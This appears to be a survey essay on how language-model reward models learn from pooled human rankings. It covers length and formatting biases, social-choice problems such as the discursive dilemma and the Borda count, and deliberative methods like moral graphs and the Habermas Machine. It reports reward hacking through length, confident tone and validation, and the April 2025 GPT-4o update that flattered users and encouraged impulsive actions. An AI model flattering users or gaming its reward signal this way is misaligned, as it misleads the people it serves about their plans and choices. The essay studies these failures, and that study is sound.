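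| Reddit (SHP) | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them. Still, an average of only four features per pair achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance.

When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the requests. The annotators had apparently paid attention to what the user asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn from their choices that any mention of sustainability deserves a lower score, even when someone asks for an eco-friendly holiday.

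Including the request in the analysis did not improve the predictions of which output people chose. The requests may still have affected the choices, because outputs often reveal what was requested. For example, one that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" shows both the destination and the budget.

The datasets also conflict. Flippant jokes made an output more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Some of these conflicts may reflect different purposes, since a person who asks a question on Reddit may well want a joke. Yet developers often mix such datasets without giving the reward model the source of each choice.

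On Arena, people often voted against outputs that refused to produce toxic content. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 examples that showed this pattern most strongly, the score rose to 46.2% without hurting performance elsewhere. Arena's voters write their own requests, so their votes may have been quite good evidence of what they intended. The reward model learned this preference, but a developer would not want a model to act on it.

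### Length, formatting and flattery

Length is the best-known feature that reward models favour regardless of the request. According to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive outputs, which are also longer. A reward model can therefore predict many choices from length without assessing the detail. But people don't always prefer longer outputs. Planorama's users chose plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step.

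Length can affect scores even when the labels contain no preference for it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the chosen and rejected outputs at random in a growing share of training examples. When half the pairs were swapped, the labels were noise and the reward model's accuracy fell to chance, but its scores still ordered outputs by length. Swapping a tenth of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss many bad labels.

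Formatting preferences are harder to judge because they may suit one task and not another. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an output's chance of winning by 48 points. Bullet points may help someone compare hotels, but the preference becomes a problem if the reward model also scores a letter of condolence higher for using them.

The evidence on flattery is mixed too. Annotators for Community Alignment preferred optimistic outputs that left out criticism, while Reddit users tended to favour outputs that stressed harms and drawbacks. Some people also ask for encouragement, so whether it is a fault depends on the request.

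Developers were still correcting for such features in late 2026. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses the reward model that did best on RMGAP's pairs but adds a penalty for length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to suggest why one output scored higher than another. The reason may be a real improvement, such as correctness, or a shortcut, such as needless length, a confident tone or validation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to look for flaws that high-scoring outputs share, then penalises those flaws during training. These methods can remove faults that are bad for almost everyone, but deciding whether a feature such as validation is a shortcut still requires knowing what the user wanted.

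### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the adjustments together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the flattery worse.

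A user who gives a thumbs-up rates a single output, rather than comparing two, and may not know that a better one was possible. The episode is therefore not direct evidence about training on rankings. It could even count in favour of rankings. OpenAI did not say what its main reward signal was trained on, but if the data included rankings, they may have been helping to restrain the flattery.

Comparisons played a part in the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users and measured their ratings, their choices between outputs shown side by side and how much they used the model. Overall, these tests suggested people liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update because the results from users were positive.

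OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A person who shows ChatGPT a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and rate the answer highly, even though she intended to find out whether to quit her job. The change should help when users later discover that the advice was bad.

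## From many people's rankings to what a society intends

Developers usually pool many people's rankings and train a single reward model on them. Suppose a national health service offers a chat model, and patients often ask it how to renew a prescription. Output A is one line with a link to the online form. Output B adds a phone number and the pharmacy's address. The health service asks patients to compare the two, and 60% pick A. It could fairly report that most of these patients preferred A. It would be making a stronger claim if it said that the public *intends* the model to answer this way.

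### Whether a society can intend anything

Bratman's theory of plans also covers people who act together. Two people singing a duet share an intention, roughly, if each intends that they sing it together, each fits their own plans to the other's, and both know this. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) argues that the ability to plan one's own activities over time, with a few additions, is enough for sharing an intention. But his account of shared intention is about small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. A 2008 draft, *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, includes a duet among these groups but excludes an orchestra with a conductor. A country is even further from the groups he describes.

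The patients don't meet Bratman's conditions, because they rank the outputs separately, may not know that anyone else is ranking them, and don't adjust their plans to each other's. Gilbert argues instead, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. Clicking on A does not commit a patient to anything jointly with the others.

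Many people can also bring about a result that none of them intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes polluters who cause severe environmental damage while each pursues their own projects. Nobody has enough impact to intend the damage alone, and the polluters seem too loosely organised to intend it as a group. Similarly, if patients each click on the shorter answer, some people could end up unable to renew a prescription, though nobody wanted that.

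The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit allow for larger groups. They argue that an organisation such as a court or a company can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements and goals and acts on them consistently. The health service might qualify, since it has a board and rules for making decisions, but its patients have no such rules among themselves. The dissertation *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups* describes how List and Pettit classify other views. Some philosophers think all talk of group agents is metaphorical, and others think people mean it literally but are always wrong. "Thin" realists accept that groups are agents but hold that facts about groups reduce to facts about individuals.

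A sceptic about collective intentions can say that there are only individuals and procedures for combining their answers. All sides might come close to accepting this about pooled rankings, because anyone can average the choices of people who have never met. A society could still decide to be guided by rankings, just as a club can agree to be bound by a vote. The intention would then lie in that decision, and it would matter who had made it.

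### Three annotators and two criteria

List and Pettit's best-known argument for group agents starts from a problem with voting. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant's confession was forced. One judge thinks only the evidence was inadmissible, another thinks only the confession was forced, and the third thinks neither is true. Two of the three therefore vote for a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground for it.

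The same thing can happen with annotators. Suppose a patient asks whether she can collect her tablets early because she is going abroad. One output explains the rules, and the other tells her to phone the pharmacy. Three annotators agree that the explanation is better only if it is both accurate and suited to her request:

| | Accurate? | Suited to the request? | Both? | Output preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
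| Annotator 1 | Yes | No | No | Phone the pharmacy |
| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | No | Phone the pharmacy |
| Annotator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explanation |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | Phone the pharmacy |

Each annotator's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not. The explanation passes both criteria if the developer takes a vote on each, but loses two to one if the developer counts final verdicts. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Rankings record only the final verdicts in the last column, so a reward model would learn that people prefer telling the patient to phone. The developer would not learn that most annotators thought the explanation was accurate and most thought it suited the patient, or that checking one disputed fact might have changed the result.

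A cleverer voting rule does not remove the problem. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post, summarises an impossibility result by List and Pettit. Roughly, when questions are logically connected, no rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, give everyone an equal say, treat all the questions alike and always produce consistent verdicts. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to let some judgements settle others. It might vote on the criteria and accept what follows, even if most members reject the conclusion. List and Pettit see this as a reason to credit the group with a view of its own.

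Sceptics reply that members can vote tactically. Annotator 1 wants the explanation to lose. If she knows that the developer will put the criteria to a vote, she can pretend to find the explanation inaccurate. That leaves only one vote for accuracy, so the explanation fails. Taking the result as the group's view would be misleading, because one person produced it by misreporting her own.

### Consumers and citizens

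People's answers also depend on whether they are answering for themselves or for the community. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy visiting the resort, and hardly any expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild. But nearly all thought it would be wrong to build the resort.

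Sagoff concludes that people have preferences as consumers and make judgements as citizens, and that treating those judgements as preferences is a category mistake. Wanting to ski is a desire, which can be strong or weak, but a student who says that the country should protect the valley makes a claim about what everyone should do, which needs reasons and which others can dispute. Asking how much she would pay to have her way doesn't test those reasons, just as it wouldn't test a claim in geology.

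Economists have replied that preferences can include moral convictions, as Hausman's total comparative evaluations do. People give money to protect places they will never see, and researchers can ask them how much they would give. Economists also point out that public money is limited, so a government that refuses to put a value on the valley still has to choose between protecting it and spending the money on something else.

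This seems a good answer to the charge that economists must ignore moral convictions. It is a less convincing answer to Sagoff's point about reasons, because adding up how strongly people hold their convictions does not show which are right. But counting votes does not show this either, and a society that has heard all the reasons may still disagree.

For the health service, the wording of the question could decide the result. A patient asked "Which answer would you rather receive?" answers as a consumer. If she is asked "Which answer should we give to everyone?", she may think of her grandfather, who has no internet connection, and pick B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between preferences about one's own welfare and preferences that take everything into account, including morality and the interests of society. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model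 that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up these answers may measure enjoyment, but it does not settle whether a model should generate such stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

### What pooling does to a badly affected minority

Even if every patient answers as a consumer and the developer wants only the highest average welfare, pooled rankings can point the wrong way. Suppose 60% of patients find A slightly more convenient than B, which is worth +1 to them. The other 40% can't use the online form and may run out of medicine, which is worth −5. Compared with B, the average effect of A is:

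$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4$$

If everyone always picks the output that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts it 0.41 points ahead. The labels don't show that the minority has five times as much at stake.

This reversal depends on how reliably people choose. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these numbers as scores, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, and the minority almost never does. A then loses, with 44% of the comparisons, because the majority's weak preference shows up as occasional votes for B. For A to win, the majority would have to pick it more than about 83% of the time.

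The problem returns when the majority is slightly larger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% gain 1 point from an output and the rest lose more. If the loss is 5 points, the average effect is −0.8 points, but the output still wins 51% of the comparisons. It would win even if the loss were 500 points, because the minority can at most vote against it every time.

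### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what day it is, or which instructions the annotator received. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need it.

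They prove that, with hidden context, the usual training method ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. If developers compare all pairs equally often, an output's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the others. Suppose the health service adds output C, which contains everything in B and three paragraphs of background. Patients who use the form want the shortest answer, so they prefer A to B and B to C. The others need the phone number but don't want the background, so they prefer B to C and C to A. If they choose without error:

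| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now scores B about 0.3 points higher than A, although 60% of patients still prefer A to everything else. This protects the minority, but only because the comparisons include a long-winded third output, C. The majority could reverse the result by falsely reporting that they prefer A to C and C to B. B's average would then fall to 40%, and A would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport in this way.

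Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, scores from pooled comparisons rank outputs by average welfare if hidden context affects every output in the same random way. But they prove that no method can always recover this order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, similarly describes alignment training as implicitly applying a social choice rule rather than discovering a uniquely correct reward.

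Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a partial remedy on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour. A reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, compared with under 4% for one trained only on harmlessness labels. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the bottom of the range. This lowered the rate to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. A similar method might favour B, because some patients would score A very low. But it could also let a few people with extreme views block something nearly everyone needs.

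### How much average welfare pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with β again standing for how reliably people choose. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model it produces. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the average utility that was achievable.

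Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If people pick the worst output over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. To see why, suppose the health service's model has many possible outputs, only one of which includes a phone number. About 10.5% of patients value that output at 1 and the others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and every other output at 0.05. The minority picks the output with the phone number 99% of the time, and the majority picks it 44% of the time, which gives:

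$$0.105 \times 0.99 + 0.895 \times 0.44 \approx 0.5$$

Every other pair splits evenly too, so a developer can't tell from the data which output has the phone number. That output's average utility is 0.105, compared with 0.045 for each of the others, so a developer who has to guess will probably lose more than half of the possible welfare.

RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues compare it with Nash learning, a method that looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes. For large β, the worst cases are:

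| Method | Free to choose any output | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about β, at most a multiple of β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The right-hand column is more realistic because RLHF usually penalizes drift from the starting model. In that setting, RLHF does badly when annotators compared outputs very different from those the starting model tends to write. The reward model then fits the common comparisons well but can inaccurately score the outputs that the language model will choose between.

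### Replies and repairs

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, shows that the exponential loss comes from that mismatch and not from RLHF itself. If the comparisons come from the starting model's own outputs, a version of RLHF with limits on the scores performs within a constant factor of the best possible method. This considerably weakens the case against RLHF. It does so less for developers who reuse old datasets containing other models' outputs, and it doesn't remove the basic limit.

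Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a different defence in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. If each pair of outputs gets only one label, as is common, and one output beats all the others, the reward model scores that output highest. They think this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But with one label per pair, a single person decides each comparison, and in the prescription example that person would pick B 40% of the time. Taking a majority vote on each pair would make the result more stable, but A would then almost certainly win.

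Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that the Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, whereas people can disagree because their values differ. She also reports that when an output's score must be a weighted sum of its features, the fitted model can rank one output above another even though everyone prefers the second.

Aouad and colleagues propose a training loss that counts only which output most people pick, not by how much it wins. The new loss gives the right order if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations based on real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But preferences in the prescription example are not symmetric, since one group gains 1 and the other loses 5. If patients always picked what was better for them, the new loss would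 still rank A higher.

Another approach is to collect a little more information about each person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader and three summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reader type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
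| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but wins just over half of its comparisons with each of the others, so ordinary training favors it. In another example, raising a third output's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues show that a second label from each annotator gives some information about how much people differ, which allows a partial correction. A full correction would need feedback from every type of person on every comparison.

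If the model knows something about the user, it can also give different people different outputs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group that a developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The health service could likewise send the phone number to patients who have no online account. But it couldn't use this method to decide which patients to see first, because that decision has to be the same for everyone.

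For such decisions, somebody still has to choose how to combine people's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that RLHF largely avoids this choice. In their simplified model, a developer can maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Suppose A helped 90% of patients by 1 point and harmed the rest by 5. Its average effect would be +0.4, so a developer who cared only about the average would choose it, but a 2-point limit on harm would rule it out. They also show that following one randomly chosen person's preferences removes the incentive to misreport. With the original numbers, B would then have a 40% chance of being chosen, so the minority would still usually lose.

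### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with norms that the people it affects would negotiate for its social role, instead of looking for the right way to combine everyone's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they suggest that developers should be able to justify these norms to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

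In the prescription example, suppose the norm is that every patient must be able to act on the answer. Patients who can't use the online form have a strong objection to A, while the others can complain only that B is slightly longer. The norm therefore favours B however many patients are in each group. The model can also apply the norm when patients ask about appointments or test results, which it can't do with a preference for A over B.

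Rankings could still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators who judge which output is more helpful or less harmful are already applying a standard, and that a model can learn from their choices what the standard requires. On this view, developers who describe their method as alignment with people's preferences are often doing something better, because their rankings are data about a norm.

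One objection is that agreeing on norms also requires aggregation. Some patients may think that short answers matter more than answers everyone can use, and somebody has to settle the disagreement. Citizens could deliberate first or write a public constitution for the model, but they might still have to vote at the end. The discursive dilemma can then return, because separate majorities might support norms of accuracy and suitability while most people reject the outputs that satisfy both. People would also have to agree on a limit on harm, since a limit of 2 points rules out A and a limit of 6 allows it.

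Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people will probably find it easier to agree on a few norms than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. They add that people may not need to agree at all where a system has little effect on anyone but its user, since each person can use a system that suits them. They also suggest that where people can't agree, developers could use norms that people *would* agree to under fair conditions.

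The first two answers seem right, and they reduce how much a society has to settle. The third depends on someone judging what people would agree to. If 60% of patients voted against the norm that everyone must be able to act on the answer, the health service could adopt it anyway on the grounds that their objection was unreasonable. That might well be the right decision, but it would rest on the health service's judgement of what is reasonable, which some patients would dispute.

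## Asking people for their reasons

If the health service asked patients why they preferred an answer and let them reply to one another, it would have to guess less about which objections they find reasonable. In deliberative elicitation, people give, hear and revise reasons, and a developer learns from those reasons as well as from people's choices.

The political theorist Jon Elster contrasted markets with forums in his 1986 essay *The Market and the Forum*. In a market, people choose privately without having to explain themselves, and economists take their preferences as given. In a forum, people have to defend what they want to others, and the discussion may change their minds before a vote. Pairwise comparison is closer to a market, because annotators choose alone and don't give reasons.

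### Correcting a ranking

Suppose a man asks a model to plan his mother's eightieth birthday, and it offers lunch at his house (plan A) or dinner at her favourite restaurant (plan B). He ranks A first because she can't manage the stairs up to the restaurant, not knowing that the restaurant has put in a lift. His sister knows about the lift, but she can't tell from his ranking alone that it would matter to him. If he also gives his reason, she can mention the lift, and he may well switch to B.

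His sister could also dispute how much the stairs should count, perhaps because their mother would rather climb them slowly than miss the restaurant. As with the word "tactless" and the wedding toasts, the reason applies to other decisions, such as which theatre seats to book for her.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument about public disputes much like Sagoff's. Suppose one group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits on harmful speech to protect people's dignity. Each group can respond to the other's reasons, but preference data show only that their rankings are opposite.

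People can sometimes correct a ranking without having stated their reasons. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues revised their ratings once they learned what they had bought, and the man would change his mind if he walked past the new lift. But other people need to know his reason to work out which fact to tell him. When a group is ranking, separate reasons also let a developer see a conflict such as the discursive dilemma, which final verdicts hide.

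### Interviews by a language model

The simplest method is to have a model ask questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented examples for people to judge. The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks: choosing online articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

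In one interview, a participant thought it would be fine to steal bread to feed a family but wrong to steal it to get back at the company that made it. The act is the same in both cases, so the participant's judgment depended on the reason for it.

Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview to estimate how likely each person was to say yes. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted rather than being interviewed. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles instead.

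The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in all three tasks compared with giving it no information, although for email addresses the gain was statistically significant only for the version with invented examples. Interviews led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Interviews with yes-or-no questions did so in every task, though the study was too small to establish this for the task about stealing bread. In the article task, interviews also led to better predictions than labels. Participants generally found being interviewed no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph.

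People's statements sometimes didn't match their judgments. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the participants' paragraphs than with no information. Examples can therefore correct a stated rule, just as a stated reason can correct a choice. But the study doesn't show that interviews work better than rankings, because the people who labelled articles judged them one at a time rather than comparing them.

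### Moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to combine many people's reasons without averaging them. They recruited 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. Their method, moral graph elicitation, has four steps:

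1. A chatbot asks what the participant would pay attention to when answering. If someone replies with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it can ask what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
2. A language model turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. The participant can edit it.
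3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's, and other participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser.
4. If most of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second for that kind of situation.

The result was a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. Suppose people judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than value A. A and D each have one arrow pointing to them, so counting arrows gives a tie. PageRank breaks the tie by passing some of A's score to D. With the algorithm's usual settings, D would score about 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18.

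This affected which values ranked highest. Among women who had considered or had an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts, though they examined only one such value.

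Almost everyone (97%) finished the interview with a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly on the graph. Two comparison groups used Pol.is, the voting platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, and rated their process lower on every relevant question. These ratings show that people liked the method, but they don't show whether the cards describe how people make decisions.

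The arrows are still pairwise comparisons, but participants compare reasons instead of outputs, and each comparison comes with an argument they can accept or reject.

### The Habermas Machine

Participants in these interviews talked to a chatbot and had little chance to answer each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets a group respond to a shared draft. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK.

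A typical group of five members considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, usually with a justification. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the members. Members ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system revised it.

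To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

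The experiment on criticisms is more relevant to whether reasons help. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one, but they may have valued it more only because they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had been given the criticisms. Groups still favoured that version, so the criticisms contained information about what people would endorse that their original opinions did not.

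The criticisms also gave minority opinions more weight. By the researchers' measure, that weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements, which matched the average size of the minority, to 0.36 in the revised ones.

### How far discussion changes views

People also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Average agreement rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the rise equals roughly one net change of side for every five groups. Agreement did not rise among 372 other people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

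Opinions changed much more on some issues than on others. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people representative of the UK population met for three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The final surveys came straight after the discussions, so they can't show whether the changes lasted.

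Deliberative polls give people longer to think. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of people answer a survey, discuss balanced briefing material, question experts and answer the survey again. America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, brought together more than 500 registered US voters. A year later, their voting still differed from that of a control group. Fishkin and his colleagues attributed this to greater political engagement, so it is clearer evidence of a lasting effect on what people did than on their opinions on each issue.

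### Rankings with written reasons

A developer can also keep the rankings and ask people to explain them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four outputs for each, and explained the ranking. Participants also scored ready-made criteria for a good output and could write their own.

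OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same outputs according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The written reasons helped OpenAI decide what to do about these disagreements. A researcher proposed changes to the Model Spec, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or were unrelated to each one. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which an automated method had missed. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed changes were what they had meant, so participants had no chance to correct a misreading of their reasons.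 The study also had no group that gave only rankings, so it can't show how much the explanations added.

*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), tested the criteria. The researchers collected about 15,000 of them for 986 requests, then had 982 people rank new outputs for 140 of those requests. In individual people's rankings, the output that scored higher on the criteria beat the lower-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged people's rankings, this rose to about 75% of pairs, so the criteria predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's.

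The criteria also showed what people disagreed about. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context. Two annotators with these views might rank the outputs in opposite orders.

### What reached a model

Collecting better reasons doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. The four projects differ in how far they tested this:

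| Method | What a model received | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | The interview, as part of its prompt | Whether GPT-4 could predict the same person's later judgements |
| Moral graph | Relevant values cards, as part of its prompt | What participants thought of the process, plus a sample conversation |
| Habermas Machine | People's opinions and criticisms, after training on data from earlier groups | Whether groups endorsed the statements it wrote |
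| Collective alignment | The Model Spec, and later participants' criteria | Whether rankings based on these texts matched people's rankings |

Only the Habermas Machine researchers trained a model on data from deliberation and tested it. They trained it to write statements a group would endorse, partly using people's rankings and ratings of earlier statements. Klingefjord and colleagues suggested ways to train a chat model on a moral graph but left this to future work. Hitzig and colleagues scored the outputs of existing GPT-5 models against the criteria and did not report training a model on those criteria.

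A direct test would train two chat models on the same people's judgements of the same outputs, one with their reasons and one without, and see which served new users better. None of the four projects did this. Their results give good grounds for thinking that reasons help a model predict what someone will say or endorse, but they don't show whether reasons make a trained assistant better at doing what its users intend.

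### Thick models of value

Developers also have to choose a format for storing reasons. Edelman and colleagues object to two common ones. Preference orderings leave out reasons entirely, and plain text puts no limits on what counts as a value, so a slogan, a passing mood and a serious commitment can all appear in the same list. Plain text also leaves the model to work out how the entries relate. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could justify providing them, refusing, or explaining only the concepts.

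They propose "thick models of value", which would give values a structure without dictating their content, much as a grammar limits how people form sentences but not what they say. They describe four kinds of limit that such a model could place on what counts as a value or norm:

- It has the right format or subject, for example by being part of living well and more than a means to something else.
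- It has a connection to real practices, such as a rule that a community actually accepts.
- It passes a basic test of fitness, such as remaining useful from many people's points of view.
- It improves on an earlier value, for example by correcting an omission or showing how to balance two values that conflict.

As an example of the last, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as part of respecting the person she is talking to, which would help her decide when each should come first.

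For the birthday, a preference ordering would record only that he ranks lunch at home above the restaurant. Plain text might add "Mum must be comfortable". A thick model could record that he wants to avoid stairs *so that* his mother can stay all evening, and that being with her family is *part of* what makes the day good. When he learns about the lift, his objection to the restaurant disappears, but the rest of the model stays the same. The model could then rule out a different restaurant that has no stairs but is too loud for her to talk to anyone.

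The proposal's main example of existing work is the moral graph, which three of the paper's authors created. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working versions.

A more basic difficulty is that a person's values leave out much of what they intend. Klingefjord and colleagues exclude criteria that are only a means to an end. If someone is choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, the researchers would record that it should allow an intimate conversation but not that it should be open. Users' intentions consist largely of such practical details. The man intends to hold the party on Saturday, within a budget, and a plan that reflects his family values but schedules the party for the wrong day is a failure. Edelman and colleagues might accept this, since they argue that following users' intentions is not enough for good outcomes. Their proposal could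 explain why someone wants something, but a developer would have to add what the person has decided to do.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

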